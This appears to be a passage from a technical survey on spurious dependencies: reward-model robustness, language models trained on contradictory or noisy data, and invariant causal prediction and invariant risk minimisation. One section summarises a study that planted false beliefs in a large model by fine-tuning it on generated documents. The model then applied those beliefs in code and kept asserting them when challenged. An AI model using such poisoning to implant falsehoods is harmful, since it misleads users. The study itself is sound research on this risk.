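Another remedy adds examples in which style does not predict quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrote answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time, and the researchers labelled each pair by which version was better.

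A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. To keep the reward model from learning to reward length, the researchers attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. Since neither answer helps with that question, the model should learn to ignore the remaining differences between them. A flexible model could still learn that irrelevant answers tie while rewarding length in relevant ones, but adding these ties improved the results over rewrites alone.

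On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new method raised average accuracy with one base model from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also adds artificial examples reached 82.5%. Most of the new method's gain came from questions about safety and reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.9% to 97.5%. In a Bradley–Terry version, the new method did worse than the earlier one on hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

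A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or format without changing the meaning. The new method did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the first benchmark to this one, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method. Much of its lead therefore comes from higher initial accuracy, and less from being harder to mislead. Srivastava and colleagues used an existing dataset labeled by a language model and did not vary any fault in it.

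### Asking judges for their reasons

A choice between two options carries very little information, and a judge could add more by giving a reason. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The right behaviour was always to handle the larger cube. In training, that cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin, and the test swapped the colours.

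Their method turns both the robot's movement and the stated reason ("the cube is larger") into lists of numbers. It splits the movement's numbers into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the preference and the remainder to score equally for both movements. After the colour swap, a standard model trained on both tasks was right 60% of the time when picking up and 82% when placing. Adding reasons raised these figures to 82% and 94%. When the models used camera images, the standard one was right only 17% of the time when picking up, as one would expect from a model that relies on colour.

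More preference data did not fully correct the standard model. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised its accuracy on the swapped colours from 57% to 69% for picking up and from 67% to 77% for placing. With reasons, accuracy rose from 73% to 91% for picking up and from 75% to 92% for placing. Colour and size always go together within each task, so another comparison repeats the same ambiguity, much as more recordings from the same batches would have done for the gas sensors. The two tasks pair the colours differently, which might have shown the model that colour was not the criterion, but the model also receives a description of the task and can learn a separate colour rule for each.

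Collecting a reason for every choice would be expensive, but with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on the picking-up task was still 78%. It is harder to ensure that the reasons are true. Hwang and colleagues wrote the reasons themselves, and the same one applied to every pair of cubes. A person swayed by an answer's length might sincerely say they chose it because it was more accurate. The researchers varied the link between colour and size but not how consistent the judges were, and they acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy.

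Checking preference data more carefully may improve a reward model more than adding data of the same kind. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people verify a small set of preferences, used it to guide language models in checking many more, and kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. Their new 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, scored 82.6 on a benchmark that tests resistance to style, compared with 64.7 for their earlier model of the same size. The two models also started from different language models, so the data may not explain the entire improvement.

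The main remedies compare as follows. The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.

| Remedy | What it needs besides choices | Fault the researchers varied | Test | Standard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored representation | nothing | a phrase tied to preferred answers | phrase made uninformative | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Causal rubrics | a language model to write rubrics and rewrite answers | none | reworded questions and answers | 60.0% | 67.9% |
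| Stated reasons | a reason for some or all choices | colour tied to size | colours swapped when picking up | 60% | 82% |

(The figures for causal rubrics come from a run in which a weaker language model did the rewriting.)

### Consistency or a link to the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the question when scoring a solution. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with a different one. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over four benchmarks.

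| Model writing the solutions | One solution, no selection | Selection with the question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Removing the question changed the reward models' scores less than removing half of the solution did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions mainly on whether they are coherent, not on whether they follow from the question. This is a weakness because a coherent solution to the wrong question could get a high score.

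The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. For the Llama model, removing the question eliminated almost a third of the benefit of selection. Solutions also tend to repeat the problem's numbers and aim, so a reward model can recover much of the question from the solution alone. Substituting the wrong question removed nearly all the benefit, which could not happen if the scores did not depend on the question when it was provided. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores most, as it should with a sound reward model, because the solution is then usually wrong.

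Xu and colleagues found a bias by changing the inputs to trained models. They did not vary the training data, so they could not test what in it caused the bias. Inconsistent judges are unlikely to be the cause, because these models were trained on labels that marked solutions as correct or incorrect, not on human preferences.

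## Language models trained on contradictory answers

A language model first learns to predict the next *token* (a word, part of a word or single character) in a huge collection of text. That text often contradicts itself. If one page gives the right date for a battle and another gives a wrong one, training pushes the model to predict both. Even so, language models tend to favour correct answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this training alone produces that preference when right and wrong answers are equally common.

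### Random errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on only mathematics. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a solution containing an error.

In one version of the data, the errors were random. The program might simplify $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$ instead of $2x+15$, then make an unrelated error in the next problem. In the other version, the program applied one false rule to every problem of a given type. It might expand $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$, so that $3(2x+5)$ became $6x+5$. A model can't predict a random error from the problem, but it can learn a false rule the way it learns a true one.

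### Counting every wrong answer

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This comparison is biased toward the correct answer when an error can take several forms. Suppose half the training answers are correct, and a model has no preference and copies the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and, if it hasn't memorized which error went with which problem, divides the other 50% among all the possible errors.

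| Possible wrong answers | Probability of the correct one | Probability of each wrong one | Correct answer's share against one wrong answer | Share against all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 12 | 50% | 4.2% | 92% | 50% |

With twelve possible errors, the correct answer beats any single wrong one easily, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer the program could have produced for each problem, about 12 on average, and calculated

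$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the error can take. The next table compares this measure with the two older ones. "Pairs won" is the percentage of problems on which the model assigned a higher per-token probability to the correct answer than to the one wrong answer in the data.

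| Parameters | Random errors: share against all | Random errors: share against one | Random errors: pairs won | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest model preferred correct answers to random errors, at a rate 9 points above the 50% expected from copying. By the older measures, the excess would have been 28 or 37 points. For the three smaller models, the older measures suggest a strong preference, but the full count shows none.

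Small models also give probability to answers that never appeared in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest. In a second dataset, where correct and incorrect solutions did not come in pairs, the preference for correct solutions appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

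When the false answers followed a single rule, the models showed no preference for true answers at any of these sizes. They rated the true answer more probable in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter answers tend to be more probable. Among answers of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found the same in Wikipedia text after replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

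The models favored a false rule when it was more common than the true one. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions used it. Random errors had less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a 36% share, compared with the 20% expected from copying the proportions in the training data.

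The models also wrote solutions to 500 test problems. The largest model got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. This gap is weaker evidence of a preference for correct answers than it looks, because a model that writes its most probable answer will choose a correct one at 50% over twelve different errors at 4% each, even though the errors are about as likely in total.

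### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Random errors differ from a false rule in that they are unpredictable and take more forms. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov trained larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on data where a program added one of ten fixed amounts to a product. The last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the amount, so a model that learned this pattern could predict the error in a new problem. Krestnikov then scored the models on new problems, using the same list of possible wrong answers as for random errors.

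| Errors in the training data | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. When it depended on a calculation the models never learned, the share was 53% to 56%, about the same as for random errors. The preference for correct answers therefore weakened as the errors became easier to predict.

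The reason the share fell below 50% is less clear. A model that had fully learned the digit pattern and copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the predicted error. At 474 million parameters, the split was roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the predicted error and 33% for all other errors. The models had only partly learned the pattern, and they may also have been less confident in the arithmetic. Krestnikov can't tell whether they had moved towards the false system or only lost confidence in the correct answer, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the larger models no longer exist. The training sets with random errors also contained different problems from those with predictable errors.

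The preference over random errors may also depend on the network's design. A model in the style of OpenAI's older GPT-2 reached only 51.2% at 413 million parameters, while a newer design of almost the same size reached 56.8%. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones. The full count also works only where someone can list every possible error, as in formal mathematics.

### Withdrawn claims and an exception

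An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour whichever set of answers they can compress most. Correct answers follow from a few rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one, as image classifiers do with wrong labels. On this view, the more complicated a system of errors is, the more probability the model should give to the correct answers.

Two experiments seemed to support this until Krestnikov counted all the wrong answers. In the first, the program chose at random among several false rules for each type of problem. With two rules instead of one, the models won 79% of pairs instead of 47%, but the share stayed at 48%. With ten rules, they won 90% of pairs, but the share fell to 39%. The second experiment used a single false rule, with its error taken from a table. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the share of the 86-million-parameter model rose from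 56% to 72% against one wrong answer, but fell from 56% to 51% against all of them.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims: that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the errors, that it appears in models of every size, and that models favour consistent errors over correct answers. The apparent preference for consistent errors was an effect of answer length.

The table experiment also produced an exception to the main result. With one entry in the table, the program followed a consistent false rule, adding the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem. The correct answer's share was still above 50% at every size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. Answer length can't explain this, because the lengths matched. Unlike the other false rules, this one left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for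 the result. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an error will do as well as the correct answer.

### Garbled text

Several studies of random errors in ordinary text have found language models surprisingly tolerant of them. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with random tokens, like the gibberish that a failed download produces. Even when 20% of the data was noise, the models' prediction error on clean text rose by only about 1%. Average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

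Their explanation assumes that no opening passage occurs in both normal text and gibberish. A model can then recognise gibberish from its first few tokens and learn it separately, with little effect on its predictions for normal text. The model can't do this with contradictory answers, because the right and wrong solutions follow the same question.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, made the noise harder to avoid by replacing individual tokens that the model had to predict. When half of these tokens were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call a modest increase. Loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.72 means that this probability typically fell to 49% of its former value. A model that had learned the language perfectly but also copied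 the noise would give each correct token half its usual probability. By this reckoning, the model learned the language almost as well despite the noise, but it also reproduced the noise in its predictions.

Peng and Jin found this tolerance while keeping the amount of correct text constant, so the noisiest runs processed twice as much data in total. Training failed until they made each batch twelve times larger. For translation and summarisation, they had a partly trained model write errors that were less random. With half the examples wrong, the loss rose by 31.5% in translation and 17.9% in summarisation. They attribute the smaller rise in summarisation to its longer source texts, which give the model more information, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

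Newer studies of larger models are less reassuring. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 runs per setting. In some runs with noisy data, the loss rose sharply and did not recover, which never happened with clean data. Larger models failed more often, and depth affected the failure rate more than width did. With 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs. Noise drawn from five tokens was far more harmful than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, which Ru and colleagues mainly used. The models lacked a normalisation step that some developers add to stabilise training, so the failure rates may not apply to other designs.

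In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced whole training passages with random tokens. As training went on, the models increasingly used earlier random tokens to predict later ones, although there was no pattern to find. The noise also made a 1-billion-parameter model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave it equally uncertain, rose from 114 with clean data to 160 with 15% noise. Some of this rise occurred because the noise left less real text to train on.

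Guo and colleagues reduced the damage by first training the model briefly on artificial sequences with some structure but no meaning. With this added step, perplexity rose from 77 to 94. Most of the improvement appeared even with clean data, so the method seems to improve learning in general as well as resistance to noise.

### Frequency, style and source

In real text, contradictory statements also differ in how often they appear, how they are written and where they come from. Frequency has a fairly direct effect on learning. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact to the training data generally helps a model learn it and removing them hinders it, with exceptions in both directions.

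Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested the effect of style. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, universities and employers. The two versions were written in different styles, such as that of a newspaper and that of a novel. After training on both, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version 64% of the time. It also assigned higher probabilities to newspaper versions than to social media versions (61%), and to versions with good spelling than to those with bad spelling (60%).

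The researchers argue that models favour whatever features are typical of texts that agree with each other. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added further biographies that mostly agreed with the first group. The model then favoured the first group for other people too, even though each group had only one biography of them. It could also learn to favour a source by whether its issue number was above or below 1,000. When the extra biographies supported the newspaper and novel styles equally, the model's original preference for newspaper style disappeared, and when 90% of them supported the novel style, the preference reversed.

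Formal style is a spurious feature under the causal definition, because rewriting a false claim in newspaper style doesn't make it true. It helps a model predict whether a claim is true as long as careful writers are also accurate, but it fails when someone writes misinformation in that style.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking the aliases to the people. Statements that began with one meaningless tag were always right, and those with another were always wrong. In a second round of training, every statement was right, whichever tag it had. The model still learned less from statements with the tag that had marked false ones, so it was partly ignoring correct information because of its apparent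 source. The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better if the statement about that alias had a completely new tag than if it had the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

Source cues made much less difference in a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained Llama 3.3 further on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The training worked better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. The studies are compatible because a source cue can help a model choose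 between conflicting statements, and these documents all agreed.

The model often applied the false claims well beyond the documents' wording. For example, it used the wrong temperature when writing code for an oven. It also mostly kept asserting the false claims when told that its training had included something false, or when given another model's arguments against them. Training on many kinds of documents affected related tasks much more than training on paraphrases of one text, although both had about the same effect on answers to direct questions about the claim.

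These results don't show what a model would learn from equal numbers of true and false documents, which Krestnikov's experiments used, because the false documents came last and few documents in that stage of training contradicted them. Training also instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage that stated it.

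## Finding unstable dependencies by comparing datasets

The language model that favoured claims in newspaper style changed its preference when researchers changed which style agreed with the other texts. Comparing the two collections of text would have shown, without training a model, that style is an unreliable guide to the truth. Several statistical methods rely on this kind of comparison. If an input causes an outcome, the relation between them should be the same in every environment, as long as nothing else interferes with the outcome, while a relation that depends on background conditions may change.

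Žliobaitė's stability test applied several models to the same observations. The methods below examine the same relation in several datasets, so they need to know which environment each case came from. Developers often discard this information. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that shuffling cases before splitting them makes the training and test sets alike but destroys information about how the sources differ. Splitting the hospital records by year preserved some of this information.

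In the sodium example, the regression gave the noisy sodium reading a weight of 0.6 and energy intake, which has no effect on blood pressure, a weight of 0.2. A separate regression on a second dataset, from the population where people who like packaged food eat less overall, would give weights of 0.6 and −0.2. The change of sign shows that the weight on energy intake is unstable, which neither dataset, however large, could show alone.

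### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into an algorithm, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP):

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the outcome has the same relation to those inputs in all environments. In the linear version, this means the same weights and the same distribution of errors.
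2. Keep the subsets that pass, meaning those for which the test finds no significant difference.
3. Name as causes only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

The last step protects against false claims. If each test has a 5% error rate, the set of true direct causes passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the intersection can't include any other variable. This guarantee doesn't require knowing what differs between the environments, but it assumes that the differences don't affect the outcome directly. The basic version also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the outcome and its causes.

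The table shows what ICP would do in the sodium example with exact readings and plenty of data. In one case the link between fondness and energy reverses in the second dataset. In the other, the link stays the same but sodium intake varies more from person to person.

| Inputs tested | Link reversed | Variance of sodium rises from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | pass | fail |
| Sodium | pass | pass |
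| Energy | fail | fail |
| Both | pass | pass |
| Named as a cause | nothing | sodium |

When the link reverses, blood pressure has the same distribution in both populations, so the empty subset passes and the intersection is empty. ICP therefore identifies no cause, although comparing the weights had shown that the dependence on energy was unstable. ICP also identifies no cause when there is only one environment. It can identify sodium only if the environments differ in a way that affects blood pressure through sodium.

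The result can also depend on which test is used. Peters and colleagues offer a test that compares the regression weights across environments, and a faster one that fits a single regression to all the data, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. With noisy sodium readings and two populations of equal size, the reversed links cancel, so the single regression has a weight of 0.67 on sodium and 0 on energy. Its errors have the same mean and variance in both populations, so the faster test passes the two-input subset, even though regressions fitted to each population separately have energy weights of 0.2 and −0.2. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) warn of this weakness in tests on errors in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*.

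Analysts can create environments by splitting one dataset, but only on a variable the outcome does not affect, such as the year of the visit. Splitting people by whether they take blood pressure medication would select them partly on the outcome and could make a true cause look unstable.

### When the true cause looks unstable

Noise in the sodium reading undermines the comparison. When the noisy reading is the only predictor, its slope is the true effect times the reading's reliability, so the slope can change between datasets even when the true effect doesn't. In the following table, the true effect is always 1.

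| Change in the second dataset | Slope on noisy sodium alone | Subsets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of sodium rises from 2 to 5 | 2/3 → 5/6 | none of the four |
| Noise variance rises from 1 to 3 | 2/3 → 2/5 | the empty one and energy alone |

Greater variation in sodium let ICP find the cause when the readings were exact, but with noisy readings it makes every subset fail, so ICP has no sets left to intersect. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) notes that, by mathematical convention, the intersection of no sets is the set of everything. Under that convention, ICP would name both inputs as causes. It is more sensible to conclude that one of ICP's assumptions is false.

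The second row is worse in one respect, because a developer who kept only the stable inputs would keep energy intake and drop sodium, the cause. Noisier sodium readings change neither energy intake nor blood pressure, so the relation between those two is stable, while the relation between recorded sodium and blood pressure changes. ICP still selects no inputs, because the empty subset passes.

ICP can also return the wrong cause. Suppose energy intake depends only on fondness for packaged food, which has a variance of 1 in the first population and 2 in the second. The empty subset fails because blood pressure varies more in the second population. Noisy sodium alone fails because its slope changes from 2/3 to 3/4. Energy alone passes, and so do both inputs together, with weights of 0.5 each. Energy is the only input in both passing subsets, so ICP returns it as the cause. The 5% limit on false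 claims doesn't apply here because it assumes that the true cause is among the recorded inputs, and only a noisy version of it was recorded.

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, use a different kind of stability that survives constant noise. They look for weights $\beta$ that make the average product of each input with the prediction error the same in all environments:

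$$\mathbb E\big[x_k^e\,(y^e-x^e\beta)\big]=\mathbb E\big[x_k^f\,(y^f-x^f\beta)\big]\qquad\text{for every input } k \text{ and environments } e, f$$

With sodium as the only input, solving this equation means dividing the change in its covariance with blood pressure by the change in its variance. When the variance of true sodium rises from 2 to 5, the recorded variance rises from 3 to 6 and the covariance from 2 to 5:

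$$\beta=\frac{5-2}{6-3}=1$$

The noise adds 1 to the recorded variance in both datasets, so it drops out of the difference. Nobody has to know how large it is or measure anyone twice. The method even works when the link reverses. Given both noisy sodium and energy from the two populations, it returns weights of exactly 1 and 0. (Their theorem covers only environments that differ by independent additions to the inputs, which a reversed link is not, but the equation above still holds in this case.)

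The noise has to be the same in every environment. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 3 and sodium intake doesn't change, the calculation becomes $(2-2)/(5-3)=0$, and sodium appears to have no effect. Repeat readings in each dataset could reveal the change in noise.

A failed comparison therefore shows that a dependency is non-robust, not that it is spurious. For example, a dependency on item 211 in the Boston hospital's records would fail any comparison between data from before and after the change of software.

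### A false link in the causal diagram

*Causal discovery* methods try to infer a whole causal diagram from data. Many start with a link between every pair of variables and remove it if the two are independent once other variables are held fixed. In the sodium example, blood pressure and energy intake are independent once true sodium is held fixed, so an algorithm with exact readings would remove the link between them. Adjusting for the noisy reading instead leaves a correlation of 0.2 between them (their partial correlation). With 400 people, a standard test would detect this correlation about 98% of the time, and the algorithm would then wrongly keep the link.

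Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, give a general formula for a simple case. One variable causes two others, has a correlation of $\rho$ with each, and is the only one recorded with noise. If the noise has $\gamma$ times the spread of the true values, the partial correlation between the two effects is

$$\frac{\gamma^2\rho^2}{1+\gamma^2-\rho^2}$$

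This is zero without noise and approaches $\rho^2$ as the noise grows, while the correlation between the noisy cause and each effect shrinks towards zero. With enough noise, an algorithm could keep the false link and lose the true ones.

Under some conditions, the true diagram is still recoverable. If the noise variances are known, an analyst can subtract them from the recorded variances and proceed as usual, which is the same correction that repeat readings made possible in regression. If they are unknown, it helps to have many *leaves*, variables that affect no other variable in the diagram. A leaf's own random variation and its measurement noise both stay within that one variable. The variation that several variables share must then come from a small number of sources, and factor analysis, a standard method for separating shared from private variation, can estimate it. With $n$ variables,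 the share of leaves has to exceed

$$\frac{\sqrt{8n+1}-1}{2n}$$

This requires at least 3 of 4 variables to be leaves, but only 14 of 100. With three variables, as in the sodium example, all three would have to be leaves, which is impossible if any of them affects another.

If there are enough leaves and the noise is equal in every variable, an analyst can recover the diagram up to the direction of some arrows. If the noise differs between variables, the method still finds every true link, but it can rule out false ones only under further conditions on how the leaves connect. Data that don't follow a normal distribution contain information beyond variances and correlations. Zhang, Gong and colleagues prove that this information is enough to recover the causal order of groups of variables even with few leaves. All these results assume linear effects, unlimited data and no hidden common causes.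 The unrecorded fondness for packaged food in the sodium example is a hidden common cause, which is a second reason the results don't apply there.

Later researchers have looked for more practical methods. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) describes one earlier set of recovery results as correct in theory but far from achievable in practice. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) calculates an upper limit on the noise variance, rather than its exact value, and uses that limit to correct the independence tests. *RECLAIM* (2026) estimates the noise variance from suitable experiments on the system and also allows variables to affect each other in loops. In its tests, taking more measurements improved the recovered diagrams. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025)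 finds that measurement error also harms a newer family of algorithms that ignore it and search for a diagram by gradient-based optimisation. It also explains why the least-squares versions of these algorithms lose their guarantee.

### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP needs a list of meaningful inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each one, passing a million at 20. Neither requirement suits images, where a single pixel means nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns its own features. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor $w$, and requires the same $w$ to be the best one in every environment:

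$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If the features included the green background behind a cow, the best way to use that feature would depend on how often cows stand on grass in each country, so the constraint would not hold.

Each constraint contains a training problem of its own, so the researchers replaced them with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

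$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big\|^2$$

The model's output now acts as its only feature, and $w$ is a number fixed at 1. The penalty is zero only if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in any environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the link between fondness and energy is 1 in one dataset and 0.5 in another, with equally noisy sodium readings in both. Ordinary regression on the combined data gives a weight of 0.62 to the sodium reading and 0.17 to energy. IRM with a very large penalty gives them 0.67 and 0. If the link later reverses, the error is 1.86 for regression and 1.67 for IRM. IRM removes the reliance on energy but doesn't undo the flattening caused by noise. It also allows the outcome's scatter to differ between datasets, which ICP would count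 as instability.

The best-known test of IRM is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Arjovsky and colleagues added noise by flipping a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour agreed with the labels after flipping in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
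| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The label noise had made colour the better predictor in both training environments, and IRM could discard it because its accuracy differed between them.

IRM, like ICP, fails when the noise differs between environments. If the noise variance of the sodium readings is 1 in one dataset and 3 in the other, with everything else equal, no single nonzero weight on sodium satisfies the constraint in both. The best linear rule that satisfies it ignores sodium, which is the cause, and gives a weight of 0.5 to energy, the spurious feature that IRM is meant to remove. If the energy link later reverses, this rule has an error of 4.5, compared with 2.51 for ordinary regression on the combined data.

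### Objections and replies

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the penalty can fail even with unlimited, exactly measured data. They reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs. The "shape" input disagreed with the label 10% of the time in both training and test. The "colour" input disagreed 20% of the time in one training dataset, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test.

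| Method | Loss in the training environments | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single scaling factor | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1's penalty enforces the single scaling factor condition, which is too weak because it checks only an average. The resulting model was too confident when shape and colour agreed and too cautious when they disagreed, and these errors cancelled exactly in each training environment. The full constraint would have detected them because it compares outcomes separately for each value of the features. Kamath and colleagues also found IRM very sensitive to sampling, because a rule that is stable in the whole population can look unstable in a finite sample.

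IRM can also require more environments than most projects have. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which the label shapes both stable and changeable features. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of changeable features, and otherwise relies on changeable ones. An image can easily have thousands of changeable features, but few projects have data from thousands of hospitals. In the nonlinear case, they proved that there is a predictor that nearly satisfies IRMv1 and behaves well near the training data, but acts like an ordinary model elsewhere. If the changeable features reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this predictor, but it means that a low penalty doesn't guarantee safety far from the training data, where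 people would most want a guarantee. The same results apply to several proposed alternatives to IRM.

The practical record is also weak. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, later compared methods for generalising to new environments. Kamath and colleagues summarise the comparison as showing that ordinary training with current networks and data augmentation did as well as the best of these methods. Qiao and Low's results on photographs of birds are consistent with this finding.

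*Invariant Risk Minimization* anticipates part of the criticism. Its theorem covers only linear models and needs more environments as the number of inputs grows, although two were enough in the digit experiment. It leaves the nonlinear case open, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a version for it. The original paper also suggests that ordinary training does well on many benchmarks because annotators label images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label barely changes between environments. If so, IRM has little to correct on those benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that popular tests leave out the harmful shifts.

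*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2021) changes the training procedure instead of the objective. Ordinary training averages the weight adjustments computed from each environment, so a strong pattern in one environment can change a weight by itself. The paper's method changes a weight only if the adjustments from most environments point in the same direction. Adjustments that point in random directions then shrink exponentially with the number of environments, but only in proportion to it under averaging. The method kept a network from memorising photographs with random labels and limited memorisation when only some labels were wrong. It is one of the few approaches here that deal directly with label noise.

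### Methods in 2025 and 2026

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial stable subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and a linear model, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every dataset. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb partly avoid this difficulty with mixed-integer optimisation, which can rule out many subsets without testing them and bounds how far its answer is from the best one. For each input, their procedure searches for the most stable subset that excludes it. If even that subset is clearly unstable, the input must be a cause.

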